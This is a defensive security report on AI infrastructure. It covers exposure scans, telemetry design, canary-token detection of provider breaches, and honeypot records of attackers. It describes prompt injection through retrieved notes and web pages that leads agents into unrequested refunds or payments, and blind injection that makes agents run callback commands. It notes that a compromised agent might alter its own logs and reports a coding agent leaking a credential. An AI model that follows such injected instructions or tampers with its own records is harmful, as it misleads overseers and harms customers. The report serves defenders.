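Delegated permissions are easy to overlook because they belong to accounts rather than machines. The refund tool acts with the company's rights, so a customer who controls the model can do things the customer's own account can't. The map should record everything each credential permits, including permissions the tool never uses. If the payment login can also change which bank account receives the company's revenue, an attacker who steals the login can redirect that money.

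Dehghantanha proposes eight measures of an agent's security. Privilege-escalation distance (PED) is the most useful one for ranking paths. It treats the map as a graph, with an arrow wherever one part can influence another, and counts the arrows on the shortest route from any untrusted input *u* to any privileged action *π*:

PED = min dist(*u*, *π*)

A higher number means more barriers. These distances leave out components that only pass text along. A chat message has a distance of 2 because it influences the model, which triggers a refund. An email has a distance of 3 because it goes through the document store before it influences the model. A login attempt at the gateway's administrator page has a distance of 2 because it influences the gateway, which can use the provider key. If the company starts requiring an employee to approve each refund, the chat distance rises to 3, but the company's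 PED stays at 2 because the gateway route hasn't changed.

A weakness of counting arrows is that they all count equally by default. An employee who examines every refund adds only as much distance as a program that copies files. The email route is longer than the chat route, but an attacker may prefer it because the harmful request then appears in someone else's conversation.

The other measures need tests, drills or operating records. The unsafe action rate is the share of test scenarios in which the agent breaks a policy, while the policy adherence rate is the share of its actions that comply. Suppose the support assistant takes 400 actions in 100 tests, and five of those actions, spread across four tests, break a policy. Its unsafe action rate is 4 percent and its adherence rate is 98.75 percent, so quoting only the adherence rate makes the assistant look safer. A third rate covers actions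 outside the agent's assigned role.

The retrieval risk score averages the risk of the documents behind an answer, weighted by how much the answer relies on each. If an answer relies 70 percent on a manual with a risk of 0.1 and 30 percent on a case note with a risk of 0.8, the score is 0.31. Cost-exploit susceptibility is the bill an attacker is expected to run up over a fixed period. The last two measures are the time a team takes to contain an incident and the time until half of the vulnerable installations have a fix. Dehghantanha outlines a test set-up for computing the measures but reports no results from it, so it gives a company no scores to compare with its own.

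### What internet-wide scans have found

In *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, Marr describes a survey by Intruder, a company that sells external scans. Marr's team took host names from certificate transparency logs, public records of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. They looked for names beginning with "ai" or "llm" and for the names of popular AI products. The search found just over two million hosts with about one million exposed services. Because the team selected hosts by name, some of those services may have had nothing to do with AI.

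The team then sent the word "Hello" to more than 5,000 Ollama servers that listed a model. About 31 percent, or 1,652 servers, answered without asking for a login. Other products were left open much less often. The team found 24 open installations among more than 12,000 of Open WebUI, a chat interface, and 92 among more than 2,650 of Flowise, which people use to build agents. A few open installations can still matter, because one of the Flowise servers exposed the workflows of an entire chatbot business and a list of its stored credentials, though not their values.

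Marr sees a rising trend because Cisco had reported 18 percent for Ollama in September 2025. But Cisco's *Detecting Exposed LLM Servers* relied on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, whereas Marr started from host names, so the two samples may contain different kinds of servers.

Other counts of Ollama servers vary even more. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* and LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) both use repeated scans. Cornelißen's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026) reports the newest count, by the security company Rapid7.

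| Source | Date | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | Not given | Scan of all ports, then two test questions | 10,600 exposed, of which 1,500 answered |
| Marr | After September 2025 | Host names, then "Hello" | More than 5,200 exposed, of which 1,652 answered |
| SentinelLABS | January 2026 | Scans over 293 days, with Censys | 175,000 seen at some point, with a persistent core of 23,000 |
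| LeakIX | February 2026 | Continuous scanning | 12,269 without a login |
| Rapid7, in Cornelißen | 10 November 2026 | Scan, then a look at each server's list of models | 7,675 open, of which 4,209 showed signs of outside access |

The SentinelLABS total is large partly because it includes every server that appeared, even briefly, over almost ten months. The methods differ too much for the table to show whether exposure is rising or falling.

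An exposed service is one that a stranger can reach, but to exploit it, the stranger also has to get something out of it or change it. Only 14 percent of the servers in the Censys study answered either question they were sent. The others may have had no working model or may have required a login. Some servers that do answer are public demonstrations, and some are honeypots, which are decoys that researchers set up to study attackers.

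Rapid7 found stronger evidence of harm. As Cornelißen explains, Ollama by default accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. But it doesn't require a login, so once someone opens it to the internet, any visitor can use, copy or add models. Rapid7 found labels such as "zzvitals-beacon" in the model lists of 3,091 servers, and 1,817 servers had models loaded from a bare network address. These entries suggest that strangers had already changed the servers, although a label alone doesn't prove damage.

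Software versions are also evidence of what is exposed. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) reports on a Censys count of servers running n8n, a platform that connects AI models to other services and stores the passwords for them. Censys found 113,926 n8n servers on the internet and could read the version on 89 percent of them. Of those, 76 percent ran a release with at least one critical flaw. Exploiting a flaw may require a login or a feature that the owner has switched off, and Censys cautions that exposure doesn't prove a system is vulnerable or compromised.

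MCP servers offer tools or data to AI agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic published in 2024. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, took 28,715 candidate servers from two search engines and sent each the message that opens an MCP session. They confirmed 7,973 live servers, 40.55 percent of which offered their tools without a login. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. However, one that its owner had meant for internal use gave anyone access to more than 5,000 internal records, including customers' names, phone numbers and addresses.

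Servers that require a login can also be insecure. Zhou and colleagues examined 119 servers that used OAuth, a standard way for users to let one service act for them on another, and found at least one flaw in every server's login process.

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, confirmed 640 MCP servers in four scans in July 2026 and tested 414 of them. Padilla reports that 91.8 percent lacked OAuth and in places calls these servers unauthenticated, which is too strong because a server without OAuth may still require a key. Only one scan counted servers with no credential check on their tools, and it found 106 out of 464, or 23 percent. Padilla's software flagged 380 servers for weak authentication and also flagged other problems. Padilla checked by hand only the findings that the software rated as high confidence, and reported 68 vulnerabilities.

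### How often to redraw the map

Of the 464 MCP servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 had disappeared three days later. Some of this turnover may come from the scanning, because the number of confirmed servers more than tripled between 18 and 21 July, from 140 to 464, while the number of candidates grew by only 13 percent. But developers also start MCP servers for a test and remove them the same day. Servers that Padilla rated critical disappeared less often, with nine of 41 gone over the same three days.

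A map can also become wrong without any server moving, because an MCP server can change what its tools do after a user has approved them. To catch this, Padilla's software requests a server's list of tools, waits 30 seconds or uses one of the tools, and requests the list again. Newly published flaws also change the ranking. Marr's team sampled installations of one AI tool and found serious known flaws in more than 90 percent of them. When the team checked a week later, someone had published a new flaw overnight, and none of the installations had a fix.

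The right interval between updates therefore depends on the part of the map. An outside scan takes little enough effort to run every day, and expense records are worth searching each month when the statements arrive. A bill of materials should change with each new version of a product, so that the team can quickly find every system that contains a newly reported flaw. Going through all five steps takes staff time, so a company might do it every few months.

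Defenders need an additional rule for agents, because the changes that matter most may not show up in a scan. Dehghantanha advises treating every new prompt, tool or permission as a change to a live system and reassessing the risks before it is switched on. If the appliance company lets its assistant change delivery addresses as well as issue refunds, the same servers answer on the same ports as before, but a stranger using the chat window can now redirect a parcel.

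## What should be recorded, and what can an operator not see?

Once the appliance company has mapped its support assistant, it has to decide what each component should record. It can't log an attack after it has happened. It also can't log everything, because other companies run some of the components, and some records would do harm if they leaked.

### What each layer can record

The table below starts with the server and works up to the model. The most useful fields are usually those that link a record to an account, a key or another record. (A hash is a short code computed from a file or text, which changes if the content does.)

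| Layer | Fields worth keeping | What they can reveal early |
|---|---|---|
| Host processes | Program, command line, account, the program that started it | Exploitation: the gateway starts a program it has never run before |
| Network and DNS | Source, destination, port, amount of data, names looked up | Reconnaissance: scans from outside. Exploitation: the gateway looks up an unfamiliar name |
| Identities and keys | Account or key ID, origin, attempted action, success or failure | Reconnaissance: failed logins, or a key that someone uses to list its own permissions |
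| Gateway requests | Request ID, application, key ID, model, length, errors | Reconnaissance: requests for models the company doesn't use |
| Prompts and outputs | Complete input and output, model version | Reconnaissance: questions about the assistant's tools. Delivery: injected instructions |
| Retrieved documents | Document ID, rank, hash, source, author, date of last change | Delivery: a new document that suddenly appears in many answers |
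| Tool calls | Tool, arguments, result, account used, any human approval | Exploitation: a call unrelated to the user's question |
| Training and model updates | Origin and hash of each dataset and model file, who approved it, version | Delivery: a file whose hash differs from the published one |

Process records are useful on the gateway because it normally runs the same few programs. If it starts a command shell, someone has probably exploited it. Network and DNS records collected outside the server can confirm this even if the intruder has switched off the server's own monitoring.

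The company should give each application its own key and log the key's ID, never the key itself. If a request from an unfamiliar address uses the assistant's key, the team then knows which application to examine. For agents, *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording whose identity the agent used for each tool call, because it may act with a user's permissions or its own.

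The prompt log should hold the text exactly as it arrived. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, suggest comparing the raw text with a version in standard characters to expose invisible characters. They also suggest counting tokens (the word fragments a model reads) per character, because disguised text tends to break into unusually many tokens. Neither check works if the application cleans the text before logging it.

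Tool results need the same care as prompts because the model reads both. An attacker can hide an instruction in a field that should hold only "yes" or "no", so Zhang and colleagues propose checking the type and length of every field. At the appliance company, 3,000-character delivery instructions would be worth checking.

The provider updates the model, which the company doesn't train itself. If the log includes the model version behind each answer, the team can check whether a change in the assistant's behaviour coincided with an update before looking for an attacker.

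### From threats to records

Zhang and colleagues start from the threats to an AI application and work out which records would expose each one. They divide the application's work into eight steps:

1. The user sends a prompt.
2. The application asks an MCP server which tools are available.
3. The application sends the prompt and the tool list to the model. The model may also draw on a document store or a memory, which the scheme labels 3*.
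4. The model returns an intermediate answer and a plan for using tools.
5. The application runs the tools and collects the results.
6. The application assembles a final prompt.
7. The model writes the final answer.
8. The application shows it to the user.

An agent may repeat steps 3 to 5 many times before it finishes. The scheme then covers fourteen categories of threat, grouped here by their effect:

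- **Misleading the model:** prompt injection, adversarial inputs, and gradual manipulation of its responses
- **Overloading it:** denial of service and endless loops
- **Changing it:** poisoning of live data and of the live model
- **Leaking information:** sensitive data, data from another user's session, and memorised training data
- **Copying it:** model theft, and removal of the watermarks that would identify a copy
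- **Other problems:** drift, misinformation and misuse

The scheme includes drift and misinformation, which can happen without an attacker, so it covers more than attack detection. But Zhang and colleagues leave out attacks during training and ordinary software flaws. Like the promptware chain, the scheme also doesn't cover the gateway's administrator page.

For each category, the scheme lists the entry points, what to record for each one, and which check to run on that record. In the paper's example of injection through a retrieved document, an agent summarises a web page of product reviews. Hidden text on the page claims the user has authorised a tip for the page's creator and tells the agent to call the payment tool. The attack enters at step 3*. The table applies the suggested checks to a malicious case note in the appliance company's document store.

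| Item to record | Check | With the malicious case note |
|---|---|---|
| ID, rank and hash of each retrieved passage | Has the passage changed unexpectedly, or does it keep appearing in conversations that break policy? | The hash never changes, because the note was malicious from the start. The link to broken policies shows only after several bad refunds |
| Source, author and age | Did someone add or update it suddenly? | The note is new and came from a customer's email, but so did every other note that night |
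| The text itself | Does it contain commands, or symbols that imitate the end of the retrieved text? | "Issue a refund" would stand out in a kettle manual, but customers write it all the time |

None of these checks is strong by itself, and the position paper by Zhang and colleagues gives no detection rates for them. The evidence is much stronger when a note from a stranger's email contains a command and the model then calls a tool that the customer never asked for. The company has to connect records from several components to see that sequence.

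### Joining the records

Suppose two customers write to the support assistant within a second of each other. The application gives each question a request ID, and every component copies the ID into its own log.

| Time | Component | Request ID | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:07 | Chat application | A17 | Customer asks when a kettle will arrive |
| 14:02:07 | Chat application | A18 | Customer asks for a refund on a toaster |
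| 14:02:08 | Document store | A17 | Supplies the delivery policy and case note 881 |
| 14:02:08 | Document store | A18 | Supplies the returns policy |
| 14:02:09 | Gateway | A17 | Model requests the refund tool for £240 |
| 14:02:10 | Server | A17 | Refund tool starts process 6120, which connects to the payment service |

The IDs let an analyst see that the refund came from a question about delivery, and that case note 881 was in the model's input at the time. Without them, the analyst would probably match the refund to the customer who asked for one and close the case.

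Someone has to build this link into each component. Operating systems record process numbers but not the application's request IDs, so the refund tool has to write both in the same log entry. The request ID covers only one conversation, so to find out who wrote the note, the team has to look up document 881 in the log of the nightly copying program, which should identify the customer's email.

### A common format

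If every product uses its own field names, joining the records takes a lot of manual work. OpenTelemetry, an open project, publishes common field names and free software for telemetry. It calls the records of one request a trace, and each operation within the trace a span.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* describes how to record a call to a model, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* does the same for agents. Both have the status "Development", so field names may still change. Under the agent conventions, software that follows version 1.36 or earlier should keep its existing fields by default, and users must opt in to the latest ones. Two products in the same company may therefore use different names for the same information. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, adds that the conventions now have their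 own repository and also cover MCP clients and servers.

Using the format doesn't guarantee that the evidence is recorded. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI events* lets software capture inputs and outputs only if the application has turned this on, partly because of privacy and data volume. A company that keeps the default could see from its trace that a refund followed a question, but not what the question or the case note said. It should check the equivalent setting in each cloud service that runs a model for it, since a service can log a request without keeping its text.

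Adopting the format also takes work. In October 2026 OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0 of a tool that collects request rates, errors and response times from running Linux applications without changes to their code. AI frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents, take more work. According to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), engineers have to find suitable places to attach to each framework, map its operations to the conventions, test the result and maintain it as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry is trying out a team of AI agents for much of this work, while engineers review the plan and the code.

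In 2020, companies lacked even an unfinished standard. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations about attacks on their machine-learning systems for *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020). Of the 25 organisations that gave a clear answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure those systems. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, which doesn't match its results.) Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of such attacks, and one interviewee described attacks on their models as "unknown unknown."

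Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft pointed out that ordinary computers already logged important events, such as the start of a process, and sent them to a central system where analysts could search them. The researchers wanted the same for machine learning. Developers would identify the high-impact activities in their system, carry out the attacks they feared most, and check that they could trace each attack in the logs. The researchers also wanted a public catalogue of attacks and a shared format for detection rules.

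MITRE's ATLAS now provides the catalogue, and OpenTelemetry provides much of a common format for the records. It is less clear how many companies use them. The security newsletter *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems* said in early 2026 that most operators weren't checking whether anyone was targeting their AI systems. That is a practitioner's opinion rather than a measurement, but it fits with Wiz's finding that some companies don't know which AI services they are running.

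The sample of 28 was small and leaned towards security-sensitive fields such as finance and health care, so the average company in 2020 may have been even less prepared. Some organisations interviewed expected their machine-learning suppliers to handle security for them, an expectation that looks less reasonable now.

### Who holds which part of the record

The appliance company can log its chat window, document store, gateway and tools. The model provider can log every prompt it receives and what happens on the servers that run the model. Because it has other customers, it may also notice the same malicious sentence arriving from fifty companies that have each seen it once. The cloud host that rents out the gateway's server has records of network traffic and logins to the company's cloud account, but none that connect a customer's question to a refund.

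*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) concludes that nobody can see all the possible signs of harm, so detection needs several organisations to share what they know. It cites an analysis of production incidents in generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the cases. The figure covers operational failures in general, so the share for attacks could be quite different. Still, the appliance company should treat a customer's complaint about a strange answer as telemetry and store it with the request ID.

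Sometimes the company never deals with the firm that runs the model. An aggregator such as OpenRouter accepts requests in one format and forwards them to many inference providers, the companies whose computers run the models. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that how a prompt is treated then depends on those providers. Similar chains exist without an aggregator. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the provider Fireworks AI disclosed a security incident that exposed some conversations with Notion AI, an assistant built into the note-taking software Notion. Notion AI users had no record of what happened at Fireworks.

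### Planting a secret to learn of a breach

A company can't log a theft from its AI provider's computers, but it can plant canary tokens in its prompts, which are unique values that raise an alarm when someone uses them. From July to November 2026, the industrial security company Dragos sent nearly two million prompts, each containing canary tokens, to widely used AI services. Moore (2026) reported in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that the tokens had revealed breaches at three providers.

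The tokens included web links and keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that the keys worked, but only for empty accounts in which Dragos logged every action. No legitimate system had a reason to use them. Because each key appeared in only one prompt, a single use identified the prompt, model, route and privacy setting.

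Dragos also traced where its prompts went. It included the address of an image on its own server in each request, so any system that fetched the image revealed its network address and the time. The researchers also sent slightly broken requests. Each router along the way wrapped the next router's error message in its own, so the final message showed the chain of routers. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way and found a system it couldn't identify in several hundred of them.

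*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of the three providers knew about their breaches until Dragos told them, although the earliest dated from mid-July. The biggest theft took place over several brief periods in late October, when attackers copied all of Dragos's requests to one provider, with a couple of hundred AWS keys in them. They tested some of the keys within hours, searched the accounts for more credentials and tried to add users of their own. The same servers were handling real customers' requests, which the attackers almost certainly copied as well.

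Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Moore infers from this that the attacker was copying traffic as it entered the provider's system. The provider hasn't confirmed this, but if Moore is right, a promise not to store prompts couldn't have protected them. In the other two breaches, some stolen requests carried a "zero data retention" setting, which is supposed to stop the provider from routinely keeping them.

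Some alarms went off without a break-in. On one open marketplace for model access, sellers offered the lowest price, turned on logging and read what customers sent. KBY Technologies also describes a Chinese AI lab, which Dragos didn't name, that opened the planted links in over half of the prompts it received from July to October.

An opened link is weaker evidence than a used key, because automatic scanners open links too. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026) reports that the Chinese company MiniMax gave this kind of explanation on 24 November in response to OpenRouter's findings. MiniMax said that its security monitoring had saved links from some requests, including requests marked for zero retention, and had automatically visited some of those links. Apart from these visits, it found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties.

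But a scanner wouldn't explain everything Dragos saw at the unnamed lab. Twenty-four days after the researchers sent one prompt, somebody posted the link from it in a chat on the workplace app Feishu, and within two minutes people had opened it on six devices in Beijing and Shanghai. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link, according to KBY Technologies, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

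OpenRouter announced on 22 November, in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), that it had removed three providers and withdrawn the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (providers' entry points for particular models), some of them as a precaution. OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems, and it is adapting Dragos's method to test providers continuously.

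The appliance company could do something similar on a small scale. Once a day it could send the assistant a test question that contains a fresh key to an empty account, and treat any use of the key as an incident. A thief who copies conversations but never tries the keys in them would not set off the alarm, so a month without an alarm doesn't prove that the provider is safe. Any alarm would also come after the theft, though the company may still learn of the breach before the thief uses its customers' data.

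### The costs of keeping records

The prompt log is the most useful record for investigating an injection and probably the most sensitive one the company has. Customers type in their addresses, complain about family members and occasionally paste a card number. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need, but investigators want everything. Pustozerova and colleagues regard how to balance the two as an open research question.

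Storage can become a problem with agents, because an agent usually sends its whole history to the model again at every step. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens. After 50 steps the history is 100,000 tokens long, but a log of every complete input contains

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,550,000 tokens,

or about 25 times as much. The company can avoid most of this by storing each piece of text once and listing its hash wherever the model read it. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest a similar economy for outside documents, where a version number is enough if the old versions remain available. If the agent can change the text, as with its own memory, they want the full content.

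Logs also collect secrets. In November 2026 an intruder broke into servers at the AI company NEAR AI. Its *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that the logs exposed two customers' keys and that the intruder retrieved data from 18 agents, including their chat history and logs. At the provider Together AI, staff had stored samples of customers' prompts for software testing. Faisal (2026) reported in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that an AI coding agent then published a credential that opened the store, and that an outsider downloaded the samples, which included five decoys that security researchers had planted.

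A program can remove keys and card numbers before it writes a log entry. It should replace each key with a code computed from it, so that analysts can still see whether the same key appears elsewhere. The company can also keep prompt text in a separate store that few people can open, and delete that text sooner than the counts and timings. These measures reduce the damage from a leak, but they can remove the invisible characters or odd phrases that an investigator would need.

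Attackers have good reason to alter the logs. An intruder who controls the gateway can delete its records. Zhang and colleagues list tampering with telemetry among the ways to poison a live system. Pustozerova and colleagues add that a compromised agent might change its own logs, and that an attacker who knows what a company reports could design an attack that would not be reported.

The usual defence is to send each record immediately to another machine that accepts new entries but no changes. The company can also chain the entries together. If *r*ᵢ is the *i*th record and H computes a hash, each entry stores

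*h*ᵢ = H(*r*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁).

Changing an old record changes its hash and every later one. An intruder who controls the whole log could recompute the chain, so the company has to periodically copy the latest hash to a separate place. Chaining protects the records written before the break-in, which show how the intruder got in, but it doesn't stop the intruder from adding false ones afterward.

### Legal duties and incident reports

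The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as software for choosing job applicants, to log events throughout their lifetime, and the companies responsible must keep the logs for at least six months (Articles 12, 19 and 26(6)). As Pustozerova and colleagues set out, the EU has since postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as machinery. An assistant that answers questions about kettles would probably not count as high-risk, so the appliance company has to decide for itself what to keep.

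Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the law doesn't prescribe fields for tool calls, memory changes or delegated tasks. They also warn that keeping logs for six months may not be long enough if an attacker prepares a compromise in small steps. If the appliance company had downloaded a poisoned dataset in June and launched its assistant in October, then in December it could delete the record of the download, perhaps before anyone noticed a problem.

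Article 73, on reporting serious incidents, has applied since 2 August 2026. Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other cases. The duty applies only when an incident harms people, infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A break-in that the team stops before it causes such harm doesn't have to be reported, although other defenders might learn a great deal from it. California's SB 53 has a similar gap, because the theft of a leading model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury.

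To find out what a useful report would contain, Pustozerova and colleagues gathered the views of 23 experts from universities and companies. Their main conclusion is that a single input and output can't explain an incident involving an agent, since the cause may lie many steps earlier. They propose that a report should cover:

- the messages, the model's reasoning, and everything in its input along the way
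- what the agent read from and wrote to memory, and where outside data came from
- how much the agent could do without approval, by design and in practice
- which tools it could use, which it did use, and under whose identity
- who or what started the task, and which components trusted each other
- any other agents involved, and the messages between them

For the £240 refund, the report would include case note 881, the email behind it, the tool call and the payment login. It would also state that the company had allowed the assistant to issue refunds without an employee's approval, which the trace doesn't show.

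The experts were also concerned that a report with this much detail could reveal trade secrets or personal data, and that someone might attack a competitor to force it to publish one. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest replacing free text with broad categories in public reports and keeping the details for investigators or courts. They point to aviation, where EU rules require staff to report certain occurrences but also require the removal of identifying details and protect the people who report.

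## How do attacks on AI infrastructure begin, and which signals come first?

Victims rarely publish enough detail to show how an attack on their AI system began. Much of what defenders know about the first steps comes from honeypots, decoy systems that researchers use to study attackers. A decoy gateway has no customers, so nobody has an ordinary reason to send it a request, and its owner can record everything a visitor tries.

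### What a honeypot can show

According to Zenity Labs' *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You*, a decoy must allow enough to look real, or its owner learns almost nothing, but not so much that an attacker can use it to harm somebody else. Zenity Labs, the research team of a company that sells security for AI agents, spread its decoys across several cloud providers and regions. If the same request reaches all of them, the sender is probably scanning the whole internet, whereas a request that reaches only one may be aimed at it.

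Honeypots record attackers who scan widely, so a company can use them to learn what any exposed gateway will face, but not how a determined opponent would attack that company in particular. Someone who wants the appliance company's customer records has no reason to visit a decoy unconnected to the company, and might email an employee or buy a stolen password instead. The emails that Lockheed Martin caught in 2009 went to a handful of chosen people, so no honeypot would have received them.

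### What the decoys recorded

Security companies ran most of the honeypots with published results. Cohen and Fogel (2026) explain in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* that Pillar Security imitated common mistakes in setting up AI servers. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* covers decoys that posed as Ollama servers. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* and Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* both draw on a wider mix of products. The newest results come from Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*. OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform* summarises an experiment with a decoy MCP server that anyone could use without a login.

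| Source | Period | Decoys | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise | October 2025 to January 2026 | Ollama | 91,403 sessions |
| Cohen and Fogel | December 2025 to January 2026 | Model servers and MCP servers | 35,000 sessions |
| Zenity | Not given; its detailed cases run from February to June 2026 | Model servers, gateways and agents | Nearly 10,000 attack attempts |
| Wiz | 90 days | LiteLLM, Flowise, LangChain, Langflow, ChromaDB, Ollama and others | Three attack patterns, but no total |
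| OffSeq | May to July 2026 | An MCP server | About 1,000 sources, of which 24 exploited it |
| Lenhard | Four weeks from late October 2026 | 14 servers posing as LiteLLM, vLLM or Ollama | 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses |

Cohen and Fogel give an average of 972 sessions a day over 40 days, but 35,000 sessions in 40 days is 875 a day. An average of 972 would fit a period of 36 days.

A large number of sessions can also come from very few attackers. In GreyNoise's data, two addresses produced 80,469 of the 91,403 sessions, all within eleven days. Cohen and Fogel link one of them to silver.inc, a marketplace that resells access to other people's AI models, so the two sets of records partly cover the same operation. This overlap is stronger evidence that the operation is real, but adding the two totals would count it twice.

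Most visitors only gather information. Roughly three quarters of the requests in Lenhard's data were for an inventory, such as a list of models or a version number, and only about 6 percent of the addresses ever sent a request for a model to generate anything. On the decoy MCP server, 596 of the roughly 1,000 sources used the protocol correctly, and 24, or about 2.4 percent of all sources, went on to exploit it. That server had no login, so the share would probably be lower for a well-protected gateway. The 2005 port-scan study gave no comparable figure.

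The 24 intruders made 248 lookups in the decoy's store of secrets. Somebody later used three of the stolen credentials on a live Amazon cloud account, twice to run AI models. Attackers also sought credentials on other decoys. Sekoia, a security company, reports that one attacker stole the credentials from its decoy Flowise server and then tried to misuse the server's agent. Amazon's decoys recorded attackers using an open-source AI tool to hunt for keys in LiteLLM and in Dify, another platform for AI applications, according to Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys*.

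Other attackers wanted free computing. Zenity found one group running a workflow of five AI agents through a decoy after using up its paid credits elsewhere. Another attacker used the decoy's model to run an autonomous hacking agent against a live French shopping website. A company whose gateway had been hijacked like this would see long, unfamiliar instructions in its prompt log and a rising bill, while its own assistant kept working normally.

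Attackers scan for AI systems even on hosts that don't run any, so a scan doesn't mean that an attacker knows a company runs AI. *Someone Is Scanning for Your MCP Servers and AI Assistant Credentials* (Santander Pelaez, 2026) examined 14 days of logs from a small web host with a WordPress site and no AI on it. About 200 requests were probes for MCP servers, language models, or the settings and credentials of AI coding assistants. The MCP requests came from 49 different addresses, more than any other category of probe. But some scans that look like a broad trend come from one machine. *Scanning for AI Models* (Bruneau, 2026) reported a wave of probes for Claude, Hugging Face and other AI products, and every sensor that recorded them logged the same source address.

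Most of these authors work for companies that sell detection products, including Pillar, GreyNoise, Wiz and Zenity. They benefit from reporting large totals and from calling harmless probes attacks. Santander Pelaez and Bruneau write for the SANS Institute's Internet Storm Center and have less reason to exaggerate. Their logs are small but contain the same kinds of probes as the vendors' honeypots, so the types of signal are better supported than the totals.

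### The first moves

An attacker who finds a gateway usually starts by requesting a list of its models, which many model servers provide through a standard request. Wiz recorded such requests made with a one-character key, which worked because of a flaw in how LiteLLM's MCP feature checked keys. Legitimate programs also request the list, sometimes every time they start, so the request is suspicious only if it comes from an unfamiliar address or uses an unfamiliar key. Attempts to use many different models are a stronger sign of an attack. The two busy addresses in GreyNoise's data tried more than 73 models from all the major developers, while the appliance company's assistant uses only one.

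Santander Pelaez points out that any request to open an MCP session is reconnaissance if the server has no MCP software. The probes in those logs contained a correctly formed opening message, so the scanner was looking for a real MCP server rather than just checking whether a page existed.

Attackers next try to identify the model by sending simple messages and studying the replies, because the name a gateway gives a model may not match the model behind it. In GreyNoise's data, the most common message was "hi", sent 32,716 times, followed by a question about the number of states in the United States. Another message asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", which some language models used to get wrong. The attackers on Wiz's decoys asked the model to reply with only its name. According to Wiz, the answer helps an attacker decide whether to steal the provider key, use the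 model for free or move on.

These questions are hard to spot in the assistant's chat window, where customers often say "hi" and a few ask about unrelated topics. They stand out more at the gateway, because only the company's own application should be calling it. GreyNoise recommends watching for the exact questions, which will catch the current tools until their authors change the wording.

A request that uses a default key is a stronger signal. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* reports 569 requests to one administrative feature of LiteLLM between 15 April and 24 May 2026. The senders tried 47 guessed keys, including LiteLLM's example key, "sk-1234". Ordinary customers never send the gateway a key, and the company's application has its own, so the most likely innocent explanation for a default key is a developer who copied an example from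 the manual. The company should therefore raise an alert even for a failed attempt, and treat a successful one as a break-in.

Many attacks give the attacker no visible answer, so the attacker tries to make the target contact an address they control. This contact, known as a callback, shows that the probe has worked. Attackers use a different domain name for each target, so a lookup of that name reveals which server responded. Free services for security testers provide such addresses, and attackers use them too.

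Wiz found callbacks from decoys running LangChain, Flowise, Open WebUI and Node-RED, which people use to build or run AI applications. In the technique, which Wiz calls blind prompt injection, the attacker sends an agent text telling it to run a command whose only effect is to look up a domain name the attacker monitors. If the lookup arrives, the attacker learns that the agent can run commands and follows instructions from untrusted sources. Wiz didn't capture the text of the prompts, but inferred their likely form from the processes that ran and from known examples.

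Callbacks are useful to defenders because this outgoing traffic shows that the gateway acted on an outsider's request, not just that it received one. To notice them, the appliance company has to record DNS lookups and outgoing connections, as a log of incoming requests may show nothing unusual. Its gateway normally contacts only the model provider, so the firewall could block all other outgoing connections and report each attempt. The company also needs to filter DNS, because an attacker can learn from the lookup alone that the probe worked.

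GreyNoise concluded that security researchers or bug bounty hunters were probably behind a campaign that tried to make its Ollama decoys contact outside addresses. The campaign produced 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas 2025, from 62 addresses in 27 countries. Almost all of the traffic had the same technical fingerprint, which suggests a shared tool. A callback from a real server is still a warning sign even if a researcher triggered it, because an attacker could do the same.

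### How soon attackers try a new flaw

Attackers can find an exposed server within hours. Lenhard's decoys received their first malicious request within five hours of going online. Cohen and Fogel found that silver.inc tested servers two to eight hours, on average, after public scanning activity. A company that made a mistake when putting a gateway on the internet would therefore have little time to correct it.

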